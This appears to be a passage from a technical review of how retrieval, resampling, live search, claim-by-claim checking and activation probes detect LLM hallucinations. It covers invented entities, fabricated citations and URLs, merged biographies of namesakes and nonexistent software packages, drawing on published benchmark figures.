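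Retrieval can expose an error that the model repeats in every sample, provided that a document contradicting it exists and the retriever finds it. Resampling would miss that error, but it can expose inconsistent answers even when no such document exists. Neither check catches an error that the model repeats every time and that no document contradicts. For example, if Alice's chatbot always answers 2019, resampling will never show her a contradiction, and retrieval can't help without a document that gives the correct year.

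Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, approached the problem by rewording questions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B without documents, and sorted wrong answers by whether any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produced the right one. For 62% of the wrong answers, something did. For 36%, nothing did, and the model never expressed uncertainty. (These persistent errors aren't the same as consistent ones, since a model can give a different wrong answer each time.)

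When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of persistent errors fell from 36% to 4%, because the model expressed uncertainty about most of them. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of those that remained on average, compared with 36% of the errors that rewording could correct, though the detectors varied widely. Kim and colleagues also tested three methods that supply outside knowledge, which corrected only about 20% of persistent errors. None of the three is a full search system, so the result doesn't show how many of these errors a good retriever would fix.

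### Conflicts elsewhere in the text

The check by Mündler and colleagues compares two versions of the same sentence. It doesn't look for conflicts between different parts of an answer, which they leave to future work. *Beyond Correctness* gives the example of a response that identifies an ancient bronze vessel as one type, a *zun*, but names another, a *ding*, as its final answer. A reader can catch this contradiction without resampling.

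Conflicts across a long conversation are harder to notice. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed conversations to test automatic judges, includes contradictions in which the "primary factor" behind something later becomes "one of several factors". The two statements share few words and may be many turns apart. Checking every pair of statements would find more conflicts, but an answer with $m$ statements has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, or 1,225 for 50 statements.

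### Whether newer models still contradict themselves

All four models in the original study are from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated its count on a model from 2025 or 2026. The most recent work covers only parts of the question. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) looks for incompatible answers by asking the same question many times, but it tests models that were deliberately trained on narrow tasks. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that factual instability persists across these generations, though OpenAI reports fewer hallucinations for GPT-5.

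Reasoning tests provide some evidence, though mixed, on whether models repeat their errors when resampled. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models questions from the US law school admission test five times each. It describes the errors of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as identical in all five samples, in which case resampling would catch none of them. But in its larger test of 1,037 questions, GPT-5's first answers were right 97.3% of the time, and taking the most common of five answers raised this to 99.0%. The vote corrected 18 of about 28 errors, so most of GPT-5's mistakes varied between samples.

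These were multiple-choice questions that contain everything needed to answer them, so the result may not carry over to obscure facts. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often than ChatGPT did in 2023, since GPT-4 already did slightly better. It is harder to guess how the share of contradictions that no document can settle has changed. Vicuna had the most contradictions but the lowest such share, because many of its mistakes concerned basic facts that are easy to look up. If better models mostly stop making those mistakes, that share could rise even as the total number of contradictions falls.

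## Entities that are not known before the answer is written

An answer can name a person, a paper or a product that appears in none of the retrieved passages. A further search could often establish whether the name is real, unlike the start date of Alice's half-day rule, which no stored document gave. A system that retrieves only before it writes doesn't run that further search.

### Three kinds of unknown entity

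An entity here is a particular person, work, place or thing with a name. It can be unknown in three ways:

| What makes it unknown | Example | What retrieval before the answer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The entity is unfamiliar to the model | Alice asks which team Ruth Keller, who joined last month, works in. | Supply the answer, if the store has it and the retriever finds it |
| The entity is absent from the store | Alice asks about the "Horizon sabbatical", which no company document mentions. | Return passages about other kinds of leave |
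| The answer is the first text to name the entity | Alice asks how to appeal a refused request, and the chatbot tells her to write to Martin Shaw. | Nothing, because nobody had mentioned Shaw when the system searched |

An entity can be both unfamiliar to the models and absent from the store, as copper horse armor was, but the question named it, so the retriever could at least search for it. Retrieval is mainly meant for entities the model doesn't know well, and it often works for them, although retrievers still have trouble with rare names.

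### Things that do not exist

An entity may be missing from the store because the store is incomplete or because the entity doesn't exist, and a failed search looks the same in both cases. If the chatbot tells Alice that the Horizon sabbatical doesn't exist, that is premise denial, even if the chatbot is right.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests how models handle things that almost certainly don't exist. Jung and Gonen invented 62,411 concepts from real ones. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" to turn "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events and works, they joined common patterns such as "Methods in" to rarer phrases such as "Intelligent Human". They then discarded every candidate that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, assuming that somebody will have written about almost any real term or event.

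Jung and Gonen tested 23 models on parts of this set and six open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on all of it. They counted a response as a hallucination if it treated the concept as real without enough caution. On average, the six models hallucinated on 33.4% of questions about what a concept means and 16.2% of questions about whether it exists. Gemma 3 12B raises both averages, which are 22.8% and 10.2% without it.

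A question about meaning takes for granted that the thing exists, and models often go along with it. This raises the possibility that a model denies a concept in one conversation and describes it in another, which a checker could detect without any documents. Jung and Gonen don't count such cases, but their figures set a minimum. If a model treats a share $e$ of the concepts as real when asked whether they exist, and describes a share $m$ when asked what they mean, then

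$$\text{share described but not accepted as real}\;\ge\;m-e$$

The table applies this to the 1,060 invented terms that they gave to a wider range of models.

| Model | Accepted as real, $e$ | Described, $m$ | Described but not accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 50.7% |
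| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 35.3% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash therefore described at least 35% of the terms after failing to confirm that they exist. These aren't all contradictions, because the model may only have expressed doubt about a term. But asking the model in a fresh conversation whether a thing exists looks like a useful check that takes very little compute. The contradiction detector by Mündler and colleagues would catch an invented entity only if the details given about it changed between versions.

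None of the benchmark's test conditions used search. Jung and Gonen remark that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain on such concepts, probably because it finds no matches. The closest evidence comes from their check of the benchmark itself, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google Search to judge whether 2,260 of the concepts exist. It flagged 4.6% as real, compared with about 7% without search. The comparison is rough, since the prompts may have differed, some of the flagged concepts may be real, and 150 of the requests failed or returned nothing. It also covers only questions about existence, which models already handle fairly well.

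Models treat invented concepts much like real but rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare concepts and only 0.31 with the rate on common ones. Unfamiliarity is therefore a poor guide to whether something exists. A system that declines every question about an unfamiliar name will also decline questions about real but obscure people and things.

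A model can abstain and still make up facts in the same response. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining responses and found false information about related matters in 17% of them. When they asked for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known incident, then described a 2017 collision at Los Angeles airport that involved a Delta shuttle train.

Wording also matters when users ask for code. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, many of which named software that doesn't exist. The models hallucinated on 64% of requests that presented the task as an example for internal documentation, but on 43% of those from a user who was learning the programming language. Each request had only one wording, so some of this gap may come from the requests themselves.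 An office chatbot probably receives many questions that sound like routine work, which are the riskier kind.

### A name that first appears in the answer

In the examples so far, the question contained the name, so a retrieval system could at least have searched for it. Alice's question about appeals shows what happens when it doesn't:

1. Alice asks how to appeal a refused vacation request. She names a topic but no person.
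2. The retriever returns five passages on vacation requests. One states that staff may appeal to human resources within ten days.
3. The model tells her to appeal within ten days by writing to Martin Shaw, who chairs the appeals panel.
4. The system shows her the answer. It has retrieved nothing about Shaw.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, write this kind of system as

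$$y=\text{LM}([\mathcal{D}_x,x])$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\mathcal{D}_x$ is the set of documents the system retrieves for it, and $y$ is the whole answer. The documents depend only on $x$, so a name that first appears in $y$ can't influence the search. A better retriever or a larger store might return a passage about Shaw, but only by chance, because the question doesn't mention Shaw. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about long texts, noting that a search for Joe Biden's name may not return what a summary needs on his education or the date he announced his presidential campaign.

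If Alice compares the answer with the five passages, she will see that none mentions Shaw. He may chair the panel, work in another department, have left the company, or not exist, and the passages would be the same in all four cases. The fourth premise therefore holds only in the weak form it had for the invented start date. Here, though, checking the staff directory would probably settle the matter, so the system could fix the problem by searching again once it has Shaw's name.

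### Invented references

References are the best-studied example. A request for reading usually names only a topic, so the model has to supply the titles. In *Do Language Models Know When They’re Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked three models, without search, for five titles on each of 200 computing topics. Web searches for the exact titles found no match for 46.8% of GPT-4's, 59.6% of ChatGPT's and 73.6% of GPT-3's.

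They also tested two ways to detect invented works without a search. One was to ask the model whether the title was real. The other was to ask who wrote the work in three separate conversations and compare how closely the answers agreed. Models tended to name the same authors each time for real works and different ones for invented works. Both methods were only partly reliable.

Invented references often contain real details. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Many of these attached real authors' names to titles that don't exist, so checking only that the author was real would not have caught them.

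Search has made invented references much rarer but hasn't eliminated them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited. They classed an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. The table shows five of the ten systems.

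| System | Addresses cited | Invented | Dead, but once real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues suggest that models may blend the addresses of several retrieved pages into one that looks right. Their description of their figures as lower bounds is doubtful, because a real page that went offline before the archive copied it would count as invented.

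They also report that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. That average depends almost entirely on Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than the ordinary search models did on average, so longer research doesn't necessarily lead to more invented addresses.

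*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 1 to 2% of citations were invented. The conversational assistants it covers averaged between one and eight citations per response, while Gemini's deep research agent gave 113 addresses. The products and questions probably explain most of the difference. The assistants had apparently chosen some of the invented citations from search results, so retrieving a real source doesn't guarantee that the model will copy its address correctly.

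A program can easily catch dead URLs. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each URL, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead URLs fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool gave no clear result for 10 to 20% of URLs, but when 600 of these were checked in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked automated visits. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, benefited less because it kept proposing URLs that the tool had already flagged.

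A working URL shows only that a page exists. The reference may still give the wrong title or authors, or cite the page for a claim it doesn't support. Rao and colleagues didn't measure those errors.

### Two people with the same name

An answer can also be wrong even when every claim in it has support. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had Llama 2 13B write a biography of Dick Hanley from retrieved passages. The model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the first is the birth year of a swimmer named Dick Hanley and the second is the death year of a different Dick Hanley, who was known for American football.

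Here the name is in the question and the store has pages on both men, but the system hasn't identified which of them the user means. Retrieval contributes to the error by returning passages about both. A company's system could mix up the leave balances of two employees called Alice Chen in the same way.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, 4.6 people per name on average. For each name, the models received five passages, which covered about 2.2 of these people. To score the biographies, the researchers compared two measures. FActScore checks each claim separately:

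$$\text{FActScore}=\frac{\text{claims that any page in the store supports}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Their own measure, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the real person who best fits each group and checks the whole group against that person's page:

$$\text{D-FActScore}=\frac{\text{claims supported by the page of the best-fitting person}}{\text{all claims}}$$

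People scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text appears to describe | People whose facts it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama 2's biographies nearly always appeared to describe one person, but combined facts about 1.7 people on average. Llama 2 scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied more sentences from the passages, but lower on D-FActScore because it mixed people up more often. ChatGPT usually described the people separately. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may well separate people better.

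These biographies are stronger evidence against the fourth premise than the Martin Shaw example. An automatic check would flag Shaw as unsupported, but a check that handles claims one at a time would approve every sentence about Dick Hanley. A reader who compares the sources could still catch the error, because the passages' titles show which Hanley they describe. D-FActScore automates this comparison, but it needs pages that each cover one person. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which pages are about the same person, a problem Chiang and Lee leave to future work.

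### Searching while the model writes

One remedy for names that first appear in the answer is to keep retrieving during the writing. In their system FLARE, Jiang and colleagues have the model draft the next sentence, $\hat{s}_t$, without new documents. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least $\theta$, the sentence stays. Otherwise the system searches and the model writes the sentence again:

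$$y_t=\begin{cases}\hat{s}_t & \text{if every token has probability}\ge\theta\\ \text{LM}([\mathcal{D}_{q_t},x,y_{<t}]) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\mathcal{D}_{q_t}$ holds the results for a query $q_t$ based on the draft. The query leaves out the doubtful words, because searching with a wrong name can return misleading passages. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a draft in which Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania instead of the University of Delaware. FLARE can search with that sentence after removing the university's name, or with a question about which university he attended. For Alice, the question would be who receives appeals. That is a search for the right person, and it doesn't check whether Shaw exists.

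Jiang and colleagues report that FLARE matched or beat other retrieval methods on four tasks with GPT-3.5. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for FLARE on OLMo 2, a family of open models. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on two sets of questions that require several facts, with the paper's own method in the last column.

| Questions and model | No retrieval | One retrieval | FLARE | QuCo-RAG |
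|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 7B | 20.1 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 13B | 28.5 | 28.9 | 26.2 | 41.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 32B | 33.3 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 46.8 |
| HotpotQA, 7B | 22.6 | 29.7 | 20.3 | 35.3 |
| HotpotQA, 13B | 24.4 | 29.7 | 15.3 | 35.0 |
| HotpotQA, 32B | 22.0 | 29.5 | 28.3 | 41.6 |

FLARE did worse than a single retrieval in all six cases and worse than no retrieval in four. On questions that call for long answers, it searched 4.5 times per question but scored lower than a single retrieval. On biomedical questions, it raised accuracy from 55.2% to 63.4% but used 517 tokens per question, compared with 40 without retrieval. Min and colleagues were proposing a rival method, though they ran FLARE with its released code.

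FLARE misses names that the model writes with confidence. Min and colleagues show the same weakness in DRAGIN. It registered low uncertainty when the model named the wrong director, Mario Camerini, and high uncertainty on "II", which the model had copied from the question.

QuCo-RAG replaces the model's confidence with counts from training data. It first retrieves if the entities in the question are rare in a collection of 4 trillion tokens. Then, after each sentence, a small model extracts pairs of entities that the sentence connects, such as a film and its director. The system counts how many stretches of about 1,000 tokens contain both:

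$$\text{cooc}(h,t)=\left|\{\omega : h\in\omega \text{ and } t\in\omega\}\right|$$

If the count is zero, the method searches for the first entity and the relation (such as the film's title and "director") and has the model rewrite the sentence. With the 13B model on HotpotQA, this averaged 1.7 searches and 87 tokens per question.

The method can't catch a false connection between two entities that appear together in the training data, such as a film and an actor the model wrongly names as its director. Alternative names cause needless searches, since "NYC" and "New York City" count as different entities. If a company used the method, almost none of its staff would appear in the training data, so nearly every sentence that names one would trigger a search. Running so many searches would be expensive, but it would at least prompt a search about who handles appeals.

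### Checking every claim afterwards

A system can also write the answer first and then verify it. The SAFE checker splits the text into claims, searches for evidence on each and has a model judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The fact-checker in *HalluHard* follows the same pattern. This approach covers the Martin Shaw case, because "Martin Shaw chairs the appeals panel" becomes a claim with its own search.

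The main drawback of searching for evidence on each claim is the cost. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues note in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls. At current prices, checking 20 claims with just one search each and five pages per search would cost about $2.20 on Claude Fable 5.2, or roughly $0.23 on Haiku 5.5. The reader also has to wait for the results.

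Searching doesn't make the verdicts reliable either. Obeso and colleagues built a checker of this kind from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, which they used to label names, dates and other details in models' answers. To test it, they inserted 904 errors into 100 passages that paraphrased Wikipedia. The checker found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they hadn't changed. If 10% of the details in an answer are wrong, the share of its warnings that are correct is

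$$\frac{0.1\times0.806}{0.1\times0.806+0.9\times0.158}\approx 36\%$$

Nearly two in three warnings would then be false alarms. A current model would probably do better. But a checker that judges claims one at a time would still approve the biography of Dick Hanley, and a search that finds nothing doesn't show whether a person is obscure or invented.

### Flagging names as the model writes them

Obeso and colleagues used those labels to train something much cheaper, a probe that reads the model's internal activations while it writes. In its simplest form, the probe gives token $i$ the score

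$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i+b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations at one of the model's later layers, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A name's score is the highest score among its tokens, because often only a small part is wrong. In "born in 2002", for instance, the mistake may be only in the last two digits.

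On long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version that also adjusts the model slightly reached 0.90. The probes add almost no computation and can flag a name before the sentence is finished, but users of commercial models can't run them. The models in these tests generated answers without retrieval, so it isn't clear how well the probes work on answers based on retrieved text.

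The stronger probe found 72% of the invented names at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. When they had the system abstain as soon as any token scored too high, they reduced false answers meaningfully but lost about half of the correct ones.

The probe might be more useful for deciding what to look up. Suppose an answer contains 20 names, two of them invented. The stronger probe would flag about three names on average, one or two of them invented, so the system could run about three searches instead of 20. None of these studies tested combining the probe with search, and the combination would still miss more than a quarter of the invented names.

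Probes also miss false relations between real entities, as Obeso and colleagues acknowledge. If Martin Shaw works in the company's warehouse, his name is real and only the claim about the appeals panel is false. The probes' training labels sometimes covered whole phrases, so they may catch some of these errors, but the method isn't designed to.

### When the name passes the check

Software packages should be the easiest entities to verify, because public registries list them. The usual remedy for invented package names is to look up every name before anyone installs the package. Invented names are also a security risk, because an attacker can register one that models tend to produce and wait for developers to install it.

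Models need the check because they often give help with software that doesn't exist. Dasu and colleagues asked 17 models for help with nonexistent JavaScript packages, and the models answered as if the packages existed 94% of the time. Sixteen of them did so for "dotenv-vault-lite", and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip for it. Across invented packages and software features in general, the hallucination rate fell from 88% for the smallest group of models to 61% for the largest. The study included no closed frontier models and gave none of the models a search tool.

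Of the 1,297 hallucinated responses about plausible but nonexistent packages and features, 77% contained code that installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, which a registry or import check can flag. In 18%, the model wrote ordinary code with real components and attached the invented name to it in a comment, a function name or the explanation. For example, a model might answer a request for a fictional security protocol with standard encryption code and a comment labeling it as that protocol. The code could run, and a registry check wouldn't flag it.

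A package name can also appear in a registry but belong to a different package from the one the model describes. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a Python package called "pywfm" for reading waveform files from an oscilloscope. The registry does list pywfm, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. A check that looks only for the name would approve the recommendation, so a developer would have to read the package's description to find the error.
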